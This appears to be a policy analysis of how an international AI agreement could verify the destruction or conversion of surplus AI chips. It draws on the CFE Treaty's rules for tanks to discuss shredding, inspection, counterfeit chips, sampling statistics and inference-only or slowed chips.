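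Weapons awaiting export did not count toward a state's ceiling, so a state could get under its ceiling without completing a sale. SIPRI reports claims that Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia designated some equipment for export instead of destroying it. This was a weak point in the rules because the weapons could stay in working order until a buyer appeared. If none did, the state could return them to its army, as long as it stayed under its ceiling.

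Russia's category of weapons "to be removed" from the treaty area offered a similar loophole, which the other parties partly closed in 1996. Russia would have to count any armoured combat vehicles on its January 1996 list that it had not removed by 31 May 1999. Inspectors could also make extra visits to the units holding the listed equipment until they had confirmed its removal. The deal still gave Russia three years to move vehicles it had already left out of its count.

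States could defend these sales and transfers as lawful, and selling a usable weapon saved a poor country the cost of cutting it up. A tank on another continent also could not take part in a surprise attack in Europe, whereas a chip sold abroad could still do work for users anywhere.

Wallner accepts that exports could comply with the treaty, but calls disarming Europe by arming other regions "at best a morally questionable undertaking". The objection applies most clearly to sales outside Europe. Weapons that NATO members gave one another still counted under the treaty and could still be inspected, while weapons sold to countries outside the treaty were no longer counted or inspected under it.

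The scale of those sales is hard to establish. Judging by the figures in *Reduction Years* and SIPRI's table, declared holdings in the treaty area fell by about 74,000 weapons between signature and January 1997. States reported 50,947 reductions. The other 23,000 or so include withdrawals, such as those of American forces, as well as exports, so exports outside the area were probably much smaller than reductions.

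Wallner saw the sales as evidence that states urgently needed rules on arms exports. Within NATO, Turkey and Greece had to scrap old tanks to make room for the ones they received. A buyer outside the treaty could add the European tanks to its army without scrapping any of its own.

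## What would count as a destroyed AI chip, and who could confirm it?

A tank sold abroad would still be usable, and parts from a scrapped AI chip could be reused in a new one. The CFE negotiators specified which parts of each weapon a state had to destroy and let it salvage the rest. The same approach suits chips, and in one respect suits them better, because nobody can repair a broken processor. But inspectors would find it harder to prove that a broken processor was the one on the register than to do the same for a weapon.

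The annex on destruction methods in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is still unwritten, so the rules suggested here are inferences from the CFE record and the hardware.

### Which parts would an owner have to destroy?

The processor die does the arithmetic, so it has to be destroyed. Workshops in China already move processors from one board to another. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* describes how a technician took the processor and twelve memory chips off a gaming card and soldered them onto a bare new board. The technician also added spare memory from defective cards, which doubled the card's memory to 48 gigabytes and made it more useful for AI. The work required specialised soldering skills and high-end tools.

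Factories also convert gaming cards for AI use in bulk. One reportedly converted more than 4,000 in a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI* reports a similar trade in a newer model.

These cases also show that destroying only the circuit board would achieve little. The technician's kit, which included a new board and cooler, cost $142. A board is like a tank's gun barrel, which an army could replace from its stores.

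High-bandwidth memory is a harder case because it does no arithmetic but is scarce and valuable. SK Hynix, one of its main makers, forecasts that the memory shortage will last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Industry sources say prices could more than double in 2027 (Han, 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027 as AI demand and*). Nikhil Cherian, a Google supply chain director, said high-performance memory makes up about 75% of the cost of an AI server's parts, according to a Chinese news report (财联社, 2026, *科技巨头转型废品回收？*). Google was also removing older, ordinary memory from retired servers and designing adapters to connect it to new AI servers.

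Companies have already shipped high-bandwidth memory inside one chip so that buyers could use it in another. The United States banned exports of the memory on its own to China but still allowed chips that contained it, if they were slow enough. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how a design company had the memory packaged beside a cheap logic die and shipped to China, where buyers could desolder it. SemiAnalysis thinks the packagers used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call the chips non-functional and believe this trade had stopped by September 2025.

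The episode shows that buyers will go to great lengths to get the memory. It does not prove that a workshop could recover memory from an ordinary H100, whose makers intended the joints to be permanent, but a large supply of scrapped chips would give buyers a reason to learn how.

Scrapped chips could supply a large amount of memory for new ones. Patel and colleagues expected China's leading memory maker to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a higher estimate for Chinese production that year, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to an H100. Salvaging all the memory from a million scrapped chips with eight stacks each could equip up to a million new ones. In practice, salvage would recover less, and older memory might not suit newer designs.

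There is a reasonable argument for allowing salvage anyway. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) reports that AI demand for this memory is causing shortages in other industries. Phone makers have started to solder used memory from old devices onto new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage spurs smartphone makers to melt used memory off old devices*. CFE states could keep a scrapped tank's engine as a spare because the number of tanks remained capped. Salvaged memory would similarly do little harm if inspectors counted every new AI chip against the ceiling.

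That argument depends on inspectors finding every factory that makes AI chips. A secret factory would need memory, and Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that memory, rather than processor dies, limited Chinese output. If inspectors could not rule out secret production, the parties to an agreement would have good reason to require that the memory be destroyed as well.

The package that joins the dies and memory needs no separate rule, because a used package has little value once the silicon in it is broken. Packaging capacity is scarce, but salvaging a used package doesn't add to it. If the package is left whole, though, it is still a working chip that someone could mount on another board.

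Interconnect switches fall in between. They cannot run an AI model, but they can join permitted chips into a larger cluster, and they may be hard to replace. Patel and colleagues think Huawei obtained its switches from a Taiwanese manufacturer through shell companies and was stockpiling them. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to list the interconnects that go with their chips. Keeping salvaged switches on that list would be enough for an agreement that caps only the number of chips. An agreement that also limited cluster size might require owners to destroy surplus switches.

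Power supplies and cooling equipment are the easiest items to exempt from destruction, because they do no computing and other data centres can use them. The draft nonetheless counts both as "AI hardware". An owner that kept a powered, cooled building could refill it quickly once it obtained new chips.

### Standards written for data

Governments and companies already have rules for destroying electronic hardware, but these are meant to protect data rather than to eliminate chips. The main American guide is Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's notice for the second revision, published in September 2025, defines the aim as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". For most technical details, the revision refers users to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard, or to specifications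 from the National Security Agency.

The public draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) states that its concern is the recorded data "rather than the media itself". It lists five ways to destroy a device: disintegrating, incinerating, melting, pulverising and shredding. The final version lists the same five, according to *NIST 800-88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a summary by BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software.

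The NIST standard would be too weak for an arms control agreement in some ways and too strict in others. An owner can meet it by deleting the key to encrypted data, which takes a fraction of a second and leaves the device in working order. But a strong magnetic field can ruin some storage devices without erasing their data, and those devices would fail the test even though nobody could use them again.

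Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise most organisations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents, so there is little reason to destroy it if the only goal is to protect data, but a strong reason if the goal is to eliminate computing capacity.

The draft also warns against shredding or pulverising devices that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because modern storage is so dense that a laboratory might recover secrets from a small fragment. A fragment of a processor cannot train a model, so a rule for chips could accept much larger pieces than a rule for storage devices.

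### Breaking a chip or locking it

Owners could disable a chip physically or electronically. One electronic method is to blow a fuse, a tiny link inside the chip, to permanently change how the chip works. A maker could also install a firmware lock, low-level software that stops the chip from running. Alternatively, the chip could require a renewable digital licence, which an authority could revoke.

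| Method | Could the owner undo it? | Cost | What could an inspector see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding | No, if the pieces are small enough | An industrial machine, but little labour per chip | Fragments without serial numbers |
| Crushing | No, if all the silicon shatters | Low | Broken silicon, once any cover is off |
| Heating | No at furnace temperatures, but yes at soldering temperatures | High, with toxic fumes to control | Melted residue |
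| Drilling or punching | No, for each piece of silicon hit | Low, but more labour | The holes and the serial number |
| Blown fuse | Probably not, if the design is sound | Very low | Nothing without a test |
| Firmware lock | Yes, with suitable replacement firmware | Very low | Nothing without a test |
| Revoked licence | Yes, if the authority renews it or the owner bypasses the check | Very low | Nothing without a test |

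The damage to a chip could be simpler than the seven steps for cutting up a tank, because a workshop could weld armour plate back on but cannot rejoin a shattered die, whose circuits are far too small to see. The damage would still have to reach the right parts, since a hole through the corner of the package might miss the silicon, and a press might crack the board but leave a memory stack whole. Percentages like those the treaty set for crushed aircraft would be of little use, because silicon shatters instead of bending.

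Destroying chips by heat needs particular care, because salvagers remove chips by heating them until the solder melts. Common solders melt at a little over 200°C, so an oven at that temperature would only prepare the chips for salvage. Melting the copper wiring inside the die takes almost 1,100°C.

With electronic methods, an owner could disable thousands of chips in minutes without moving them. But a locked chip looks the same as a working one, and its memory can still be salvaged. Locks can also fail. The technician who rebuilt the gaming card loaded leaked, modified firmware onto it, so controlling the official firmware does not guarantee control over the hardware.

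*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) treats irreversibility as a scale, measured by how costly and difficult a step is to reverse, and distinguishes it from verification. Inspections may deter a state from reversing a step, but they cannot physically prevent it. A revoked licence is therefore near the low end of the scale however often inspectors check it, while a shredded die is at the high end even if they never return. The state could still build or buy another chip.

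The draft by Scher and colleagues would accept either destruction or "rendering permanently inoperable", which could include a fuse that permanently disables the chip. Citing an earlier study, they estimate that ideal mechanisms for controlling chips remotely would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might take only months. Until then, an electronic lock could keep surplus chips idle until they are shredded, but locked chips should still be counted.

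### A sample rule

A rule in the style of the Protocol on Reduction might read as follows:

1. The owner presents each chip as a complete assembly, with every processor die and memory stack in place and the package mounted on its numbered board.
2. Inspectors check that the chip's identity and performance match the register.
3. The owner removes any cooler or metal cover, so that the silicon is visible.
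4. The owner then uses one of two methods. It may shred the package into pieces no more than 5 millimetres long while inspectors watch. Or it may leave the package on the board, punch a hole at least 5 millimetres wide through the middle of every processor die and memory stack, and keep the remains for inspection.
5. The owner may salvage everything outside the package, but salvaged switches stay on the register.

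The limit of 5 millimetres is based on the size of the memory stacks, which are roughly 11 millimetres on each side. A limit of 20 millimetres could let whole stacks through. The treaty's limit for shredded vehicles, 500 by 500 by 1,000 millimetres, would be useless here because Nvidia's DGX H100, a complete server with eight chips, would fit within it.

Shredding is fast, but inspectors have to watch it throughout, as with Germany's machine for armoured vehicles. Punching takes more handling but leaves the serial number on the board, so inspectors could check it against their list later. A large owner would probably prefer to shred, while a university with 50 surplus chips might find punching easier.

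The rule works for a chip with one or two processor dies and several memory stacks, but some designs would defeat it. The American company Cerebras makes a processor from a single piece of silicon of about 46,000 square millimetres, and designs it to route around faulty areas. A 5-millimetre hole would remove less than 0.05% of that surface. The hole might crack the whole piece, but the rule should not rely on that. It could require one hole for every few square centimetres, or shredding for very large processors.

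New chip designs would raise similar problems every year. The CFE parties could write rules for particular tanks and aircraft because those models changed slowly. A chip agreement would need a technical body that could approve a punching pattern for each new model, much as the Joint Consultative Group approved new methods.

Owners would object most to the loss of the memory. If the parties were confident they could monitor chip production, they could let owners remove the memory under supervision and sell it to declared manufacturers. Until then, destroying the memory would be safer.

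### Is it the right chip?

CFE inspectors identified a tank by the factory number on its parts. AI chips have serial numbers too, but a label is easy to copy. 3DTested's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* reports that a repair shop found a card on which someone had relabelled a cheaper processor as an expensive one and added counterfeit memory chips. The source is weak, but the trick is plausible, and a fake chip submitted for destruction would not need to work.

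A cryptographic identity is much harder to fake than a label. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and publishes a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A chip with a copied label but no secret key cannot produce a valid signature. Nvidia's H100 already has a key of this kind, which customers can use to check that they are running on genuine hardware.

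This is better evidence than a number stamped on a tank, but the key identifies only the processor and doesn't show whether the memory beside it is original. A dead chip can't be checked this way, and older models may have no suitable key. Someone also has to vouch for the list of public keys. A Chinese inspector might not want to rely on Nvidia for that, and an American inspector might not want to rely on Huawei.

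Dummies let an owner keep more working chips than the limit allows. Suppose a company has 100 working chips and may keep 60. It declares only 90 of them and fills the other ten places on the register with dead chips from a repair shop. It then destroys the ten dead chips and 30 working ones. Inspectors have seen it destroy 40 chips, and 60 remain on the register, but the company still has 70 working chips.

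The treaty guarded against a similar trick with tanks by requiring a complete assembly. That rule would help less with chips, because a complete assembly can still be broken or much less powerful than labeled.

Inspectors would need to test chips before destruction to confirm that they work. They could give each chip a long calculation with random inputs, check the answer and measure how long it took. They could also fill its memory with random data and read it back, which would expose missing or dead memory stacks. They would have to disconnect the equipment from outside networks during these tests, or real chips elsewhere could supply the answers. They could also measure power use, since a chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts.

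The best time for the first test is when the owner declares its chips. If a chip passes then and fails a year later, inspectors can match its board and package to their earlier records and give credit for it. The parties could also allow a small, capped number of chips that were already dead at the declaration. The CFE parties did something similar for derelict tanks in 1995.

After the final test, inspectors would have to prevent anyone from swapping the chips. They could put numbered seals on the rack or server and stay with it until its chips reached the shredder. CFE inspectors could leave for weeks between the opening and closing visits because the tanks' numbers survived. Shredding would destroy the chips' numbers, so even an hour's gap in supervision would weaken the proof that the tested chips were the ones shredded.

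Inspectors may not need to test every chip thoroughly. If a share *p* of a batch are dummies, the probability that a random sample of *n* chips contains none of them is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% dummies and a sample of 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the batch held 10,000 chips or a million.

Sampling is less effective against small-scale cheating. To have the same chance of finding 16 dummies in a batch of 100,000, inspectors would have to test about 17,000 chips. The quick identity check could cover every chip, because software can query a whole rack at once. Inspectors could reserve the longer test for a random sample chosen after the owner delivers the batch.

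### Could inspectors keep up?

By Harahan and Kuhn's count, CFE states disposed of 50,170 weapons in 40 months, or about 1,250 a month. If a chip agreement required the destruction of 10 million chips in the same time, states would have to destroy 250,000 a month, about 200 times the CFE rate.

The comparison is less daunting if inspectors handle whole racks or servers.

| Unit that inspectors handle | Total units | Units a month | Compared with the CFE pace |
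|---|---|---|---|
| Single chips | 10,000,000 | 250,000 | 200 times |
| Eight-chip servers | 1,250,000 | 31,250 | 25 times |
| 72-chip racks | About 139,000 | About 3,470 | 2.8 times |

The last row is optimistic, because many existing chips are in smaller servers. But racks are easier to reach than tanks were. They are indoors, often with thousands at one site, and already have the power and cooling needed for a test.

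A team that needed half an hour per rack could test 16 in an eight-hour day. Destroying 139,000 racks in 40 months means destroying about 114 a day, so seven or eight teams working every day could test them all. Travel, faults and disputes would raise the number of teams needed, perhaps several times over, but the staff would still be manageable for an international agreement.

Shredding would not be the bottleneck either, because 250,000 packages a month is fewer than six a minute around the clock, which a handful of machines could probably manage. Taking the hardware apart might need more people. If each chip took 15 minutes to remove and prepare, 10 million chips would need 2.5 million hours of labour, or about 390 full-time workers for 40 months. An owner in a hurry could avoid this work by shredding whole boards, but would give up the salvage.

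These figures are illustrative, since nobody has timed such a process. They suggest that the number of chips is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, if owners keep them at large sites. A million chips scattered among offices and small server rooms could take more time to inspect than 10 million in large data centres.

Some of the treaty's rules would scale badly to chips. Its 1.5% allowance for accidents let the Soviet Union write off 197 tanks, too few for an offensive. The same percentage of a one-million-chip ceiling would be 15,000 chips.

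An owner that falsely reported 15,000 H100s as lost could use them to carry out a forbidden training run in a day. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier for a cluster of 16, they would need less than 19 hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs.

Chips do not need such a generous rule, because a failed chip normally stays in its server, whereas an aircraft can be lost at sea. An agreement could refuse credit unless the owner produced the remains. For fires and other rare cases where nothing identifiable survived, it could allow credit for a small fixed number of chips instead of a percentage.

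### Protecting secrets

Inspecting an AI data centre is more sensitive than inspecting a yard of old tanks, because inspectors might learn how a company connects its chips, which customers it serves or how it trains its models. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that governments may regard on-site inspections as intrusive, with risks to privacy and sovereignty.

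Most of the data is easy to protect. Before inspectors arrived, owners could remove storage drives and wipe or destroy them under the NIST guidelines. High-bandwidth memory would lose its contents once the owner cut the power. Inspectors would then start the servers with test software, without needing access to a customer's files or an AI model.

The design of the data centre is harder to hide. An owner could move surplus racks to a separate hall with its own power and cooling, so that inspectors never entered the rest of the site. Testing a rack of 72 chips would take at least 72 kilowatts, which an ordinary scrapyard could not supply. Someone could also swap chips during the move, so inspectors would need to check the chips' identities again on arrival.

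Google designs chips mainly for its own use, and companies like it would worry that a rival could learn something from an intact one. Inspectors should therefore have no right to take samples, and the owner should keep the fragments. CFE inspectors could bring cameras to a reduction site, but chip inspectors might have to leave theirs outside or use cameras owned jointly by both sides.

The owner might fear that the inspectors' test software would copy secrets, while the inspectors might fear that the owner's computers would fake the results. To reduce both risks, the inspectors could bring two identical test computers. The owner would choose one for the test and keep the other to take apart. The inspectors could not know in advance which one the owner would take apart, so hiding a spying device in either would risk discovery. After the test, the computer would report only each chip's identity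 and whether it had passed.

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a similar safeguard for inspections of AI training. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site, and the owner can supervise and log their access to training data. Confirming that chips were destroyed should require less access, because inspectors need to know what the hardware can do but not how the company used it.

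The inspectors could come from other states, as they did under the CFE Treaty, or from an international body. Either way, they would need engineers who understand the hardware. Many of those engineers work for the companies that make or own the chips, so a body that hired them would need rules on conflicts of interest. Manufacturers could provide keys and technical data, but another party should be able to repeat the test without their help.

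### Chips that never reach the site

A certificate of destruction covers only the chips an owner presents. A state could shred a million chips in front of inspectors while running 10,000 others in secret, and every certificate would be accurate. The CFE Treaty had the same limitation, but hidden chips can work at full speed, whereas an army would struggle to train and fight with tanks it kept out of sight.

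Finding them would take other methods. Wasil and colleagues suggest satellite and thermal images, electricity data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. They also describe ways to evade each one. A state could build underground, release waste heat into a large body of water, or put a data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. It could hide purchases behind shell companies and avoid customs checks by making its own chips or using older ones.

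Comparing records might provide the best evidence. If a manufacturer's records showed sales of 100,000 chips to companies in a country, but the register and destruction certificates accounted for only 92,000, inspectors could ask about the other 8,000 by serial number. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, however, and smuggled chips might appear in the wrong country's records.

Owners could also move hardware before the counting began, as the Soviet Union did with its tanks. When the United States announced new limits on memory exports in December 2024, it did not require full compliance for about a month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in that month, enough for about 875,000 Ascend 910C chips.

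## Could surplus AI chips be converted instead of destroyed?

Shredding a working chip wastes something that people could still use. The CFE Treaty let states convert some of their surplus tanks and armoured vehicles into civilian machines instead of destroying them. Chip owners would like a similar option, but it is much harder to design.

### Bulldozers and fire engines

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* allowed only nine types of vehicle to be converted. Six were tanks (the Soviet T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64 and T-72, and the German Leopard 1) and three were armoured combat vehicles (the BMP-1, BTR-60 and OT-64). The protocol listed 14 permitted uses for converted vehicles, including bulldozers, cranes, fire engines, quarry vehicles and machines for cleaning up oil spills.

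The parties could change either list without amending the treaty. In October 1993, the Joint Consultative Group (1993) added the PT-76, a light amphibious tank that the treaty counted as an armoured combat vehicle, and required an extra step to disable it.

A state could convert up to 150 tanks or 5.7% of its tank ceiling, whichever was greater, but no more than 750 tanks. For armoured combat vehicles, the limit was 150 or 15% of the ceiling, whichever was greater, but no more than 3,000. The table applies these rules to the ceilings and liabilities that Koulik and Kokoski list.

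| State | Tanks it could convert | Share of its tank liability | Armoured vehicles it could convert | Share of its armoured vehicle liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 749 | 10% | 3,000 | 30% |
| Germany | 237 | 8% | 516 | 9% |
| United States | 228 | 12% | 805 | All |
| Poland | 150 | 13% | 322 | All |
| Romania | 150 | 10% | 315 | 31% |

The negotiators seem to have chosen the percentages to fit the Soviet Union, since applying them to the Soviet ceilings gives almost exactly the maximum in both categories. That would make sense, because the *Article-by-Article Analysis* names the Soviet Union as the main supporter of conversion.

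The treaty let the United States keep 4,006 tanks and convert up to 5.7% of that number, or 228. But the list of vehicles that could be converted included no American models, so the United States could not have converted any of its own designs unless the Joint Consultative Group had added them.

### Disable first, rebuild later

Conversion had two stages. In the first, at the reduction site, workers removed the turret and ruined the gun as they would on a tank being scrapped. They left the final drives intact because a bulldozer needs them to move. Instead, they cut away the roof armour from the front of the hull to the middle of the turret opening, along with the upper part of the sides and at least the top third of the sloping front plate. This left an open, unarmed chassis that could still drive. On an armoured combat vehicle, they cut off the roof of the crew or troop compartment and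 at least the top 300 millimetres of its sides.

The vehicle stopped counting against the ceiling at this point. The Soviet Union had argued for this rule to make the 40-month deadline easier to meet. A workshop then built the civilian machine. Inspectors could not watch this second stage, but they could examine some of the finished vehicles.

The owning state had to report each disabled vehicle in its regular data exchanges until the conversion was complete. If it abandoned the conversion, it had to destroy the vehicle before the conversion deadline. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* calls this an important provision because it kept the state accountable for half-finished vehicles.

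The order of the stages protected the other parties, because a state that ran out of money halfway through was left with a disabled tank instead of a working one. A rule for chips could similarly give no credit until the owner had permanently altered the chip, whatever the owner planned to do with it afterwards.

Some of the permitted uses, such as towing, rescue and casualty evacuation, could also have helped an army. The negotiators understood that the converted vehicles were for civilians, and the protocol barred states from putting them into service with their conventional armed forces.

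### Lighter alterations

The treaty had looser rules for some other equipment. Koulik and Kokoski describe an option to disarm up to 550 combat-capable training aircraft from seven Soviet models. This could have covered more than a third of the combat aircraft reductions the Soviet Union had to make. The state could choose how to disarm the aircraft and keep flying them as trainers.

A multi-purpose attack helicopter could become a "combat support" helicopter if its owner removed the equipment for guided weapons. It could keep guns, unguided rockets and bombs. Each helicopter had to have the manufacturer's serial number stamped into a main part of its frame, which would help inspectors recognise it later.

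The MT-LB carrier needed even less alteration. Workers replaced some of its seats with ammunition racks. They had to weld the racks in at least six places, but could do so outside a reduction site. Cutting out the racks and refitting the seats would have been much easier than rebuilding a tank's gun mount.

The treaty also let the Soviet Union keep up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters outside the limits because they carried equipment for reconnaissance, spotting targets or taking samples. NATO objected that the Soviet Union could quickly turn them into attack helicopters, but acknowledged that there were few of them.

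According to the Arms Control Association, Russia later went further and left more than 180 armoured combat vehicles out of its July 1997 data by marking them as ambulances. That label does not stop a vehicle from carrying soldiers, just as calling a chip "inference only" would not stop it from training a model.

### Why conversion stayed rare

The main accounts of the treaty do not give a separate total for converted vehicles. The original caps allowed the Soviet Union and its five allies to convert about 1,500 tanks and 4,500 armoured combat vehicles. The number actually converted was probably much lower, since states made most of their reductions by cutting weapons up.

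Converted vehicles were not worth much. *The Cost of Disarmament* (Kopte, Renner and Wilke, 1996) says that most military hardware has little civilian value. *Coping with Surplus Weapons* (Bowers, Laurance and colleagues, 1995) calls conversion the most constructive way to deal with a surplus, but says it works for only a few kinds of equipment, such as trucks, helicopters and radar. Other equipment is too inefficient for civilian work because it was designed for demanding military tasks.

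The Soviet army offered hundreds of old T-55 tanks to industry at discounts of up to 66%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On Sale*. Railways in western Siberia bought several to tow broken-down engines, and the Russian road ministry bought several more. A 36-ton tracked vehicle was useful on bad ground if the price was low, but few civilian jobs needed one.

Conversion was also probably more expensive than scrapping. Workers had to ruin the gun and cut up the armour in both cases, but conversion also required a workshop to build a new machine. Governments that complained about the cost of cutting up tanks had little reason to pay for the extra work.

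Unlike tanks, AI chips are already civilian equipment, and owners could still earn money from a slightly restricted chip. Most owners would probably choose conversion over shredding, so the details of the conversion rule would matter far more than they did for tanks.

### What would a converted chip lose?

A bulldozer made from a tank is fairly safe because it has no gun. Workers could remove the gun without affecting the tank's ability to push earth, which depends on its engine and tracks.

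An AI chip cannot be divided in this way. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same circuits can analyse medical scans or carry out a forbidden training run.

Other disarmament programmes offer closer comparisons. Under a 1992 agreement, the United States arranged to buy 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads, a deal Kopte and colleagues valued at about $11.9 billion. Diluting the uranium from at least 90% enrichment to below 5% made it suitable for power stations. A state would have to re-enrich the diluted uranium to use it in weapons again.

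Missiles are a harder case. Bowers and colleagues single them out for special treatment partly because they can serve as space launchers, which gives owners a reason not to scrap them. The US Air Force, for example, was selling a small share of its retired ballistic missiles for launching satellites.

An unaltered AI chip is like a missile, because its use depends on its owner's intentions. A permanently slowed chip would be more like diluted uranium, because an owner would need many more chips to do the same amount of forbidden work.

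### Weaker links between chips

Export controls have already tested a limit on the speed of links between chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded a computing threshold and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. A year later, the United States dropped link speed from the test and restricted the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fast links but much slower arithmetic.

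| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | Link speed, gigabytes a second | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 900 | 4.0 |

The H800's slower links did not prevent large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. The model used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to process each token (a short piece of text), and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than three times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

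DeepSeek's engineers coped with the slower links by reducing the data that chips exchanged and running calculations during the exchanges. The H800 still had more than 40% of the H100's link speed, so the case does not show that a much deeper cut would fail.

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, described such a design in 2024. Under their "fixed set" proposal, a chip could exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips. An owner could run a model within one group but would struggle to combine many groups for a large training run.

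Whether an owner could undo the restriction depends on where it is. Removing switches or cutting connections on a circuit board alters the server but leaves the chip intact, so the owner could move the chip to another board. A permanent change inside the chip would be much harder to reverse, but existing chips may have no suitable mechanism for making one.

Even if the restriction on links between groups of chips were permanent, each group could still run models at full speed. The restriction would also become less effective as engineers found ways to train models with less communication.

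### Chips for inference only

An agreement could restrict surplus chips to inference, which means running finished models. For example, the chips could be made to accept only models and programs that an authority had approved. Hospitals and businesses could then keep using AI while training slowed.

This type of lock would have to withstand attacks by the owner, who has the chip and can work on it for years. Users have already removed restrictions on some consumer products, including a limit that Nvidia placed on cryptocurrency mining.

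A related weakness affects the reports that protected processors produce to prove what software they are running. In October 2025, university researchers showed that an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge such reports from some server processors. This is a poor sign for locks on chips already in use, though it does not prove that every future lock will fail.

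Recent efforts to build controls into chips have concentrated on the simpler problem of locating them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for exported chips. In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. By December, it had developed optional software that could help customers confirm where their chips were. These measures could help find smuggled chips, but they can't determine what a chip is calculating.

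Even a perfect lock would leave two problems. First, inference can itself be dangerous, since an owner could use a powerful model to find software vulnerabilities or carry out AI research. Second, inference contributes to training, because developers often have a model produce many answers and then train it on the best ones.

Locked chips would also free unlocked ones for training. Suppose a company may keep 100 chips and uses 50 for inference and 50 for training. If it could also keep 50 inference-only chips outside the limit, it could move all its inference to them and use all 100 unlocked chips for training. Its training capacity would double even though every lock worked. An agreement therefore should not count inference-only chips as destroyed.

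Slowing a chip's arithmetic would be more reliable than judging what the chip is doing. The speed at which a model generates text often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. The H20 suits this work because it has fast memory, even though its peak arithmetic speed is only 15% of the H100's. If a manufacturer could permanently switch off most of an H100's arithmetic units, the chip would train models much more slowly but could still run many of them well.

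Manufacturers already switch off parts of chips at the factory. The H100's full design has 144 blocks of processing circuits, but Nvidia enables only 132 in the main data centre version, which lets it sell chips with a few faulty blocks. It is unclear whether a manufacturer could permanently switch off parts of a chip after selling it.

### Scientific computing

Owners could also give or sell surplus chips to laboratories that simulate the weather, new materials or airflow over a wing. Unless the hardware were modified, this would change who uses the chips but would not convert them, because the laboratory could start training AI models on them the same day.

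Physical conversion may be possible for some chips, because many simulations need more precise numbers than AI does. Simulations often use 64 bits per number, while AI training commonly uses 16 or 8. An H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, roughly a thirtieth of its 8-bit rate. If a manufacturer could permanently disable the fast, low-precision circuits without affecting the others, the chip would lose most of its value for AI but remain useful for simulations.

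This would be the closest equivalent to removing a tank's gun, but the remaining circuits could still train a model slowly. At half their peak rate, 10,000 converted H100s would need about 35 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, while the same number of unaltered H100s could do it in about 28 hours.

Conversion would work better for some chips than others. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra does only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a converted one would be of little use for this kind of simulation. Scientists also increasingly use AI models, for example to predict the weather or the shapes of proteins, and converted chips would be much less useful for that work.

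### Small lots

An agreement could instead break up large clusters and send the chips to schools, clinics and small companies. Batches of 16 or fewer H100s would not have to be declared under the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft.

But the chips would be unchanged, and someone could buy many lots and recombine them. The buyer might not even need to bring the chips to one place. In 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training of a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet, using servers with eight H100s each on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations.

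The run was only 6% of the level the draft would ban, but six times the level at which it would require supervision. Each server was small enough to be exempt from the rule on declaring clusters. Larger runs would be harder to coordinate, but the case suggests that keeping servers far apart is not a dependable restriction by itself.

Scattering the chips would also make them harder to track. Inspectors can visit one building with 100,000 chips far more easily than 6,250 buildings with 16 each. If an agreement allowed small lots at all, it should keep the chips on the register and require owners to report sales.

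### Whole chips in monitored facilities

The least wasteful choice is to leave the chips intact and supervise them, as Scher and colleagues propose. Owners could keep using them for approved work or switch them off until the parties agreed to a higher limit.

The CFE Treaty's closest equivalent was its lower limit on ground weapons in active units. Weapons in designated storage still counted towards the overall ceilings. A state could exclude decommissioned weapons from those ceilings, but only up to 1% of its holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater, and it had to keep them at no more than eight declared sites.

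A chip agreement could likewise have one limit for all chips and a lower limit for those outside monitored facilities. Owners would then have to move some of their chips into monitored facilities but would not have to destroy them. If the total number of chips had to fall, moving them would not be enough.

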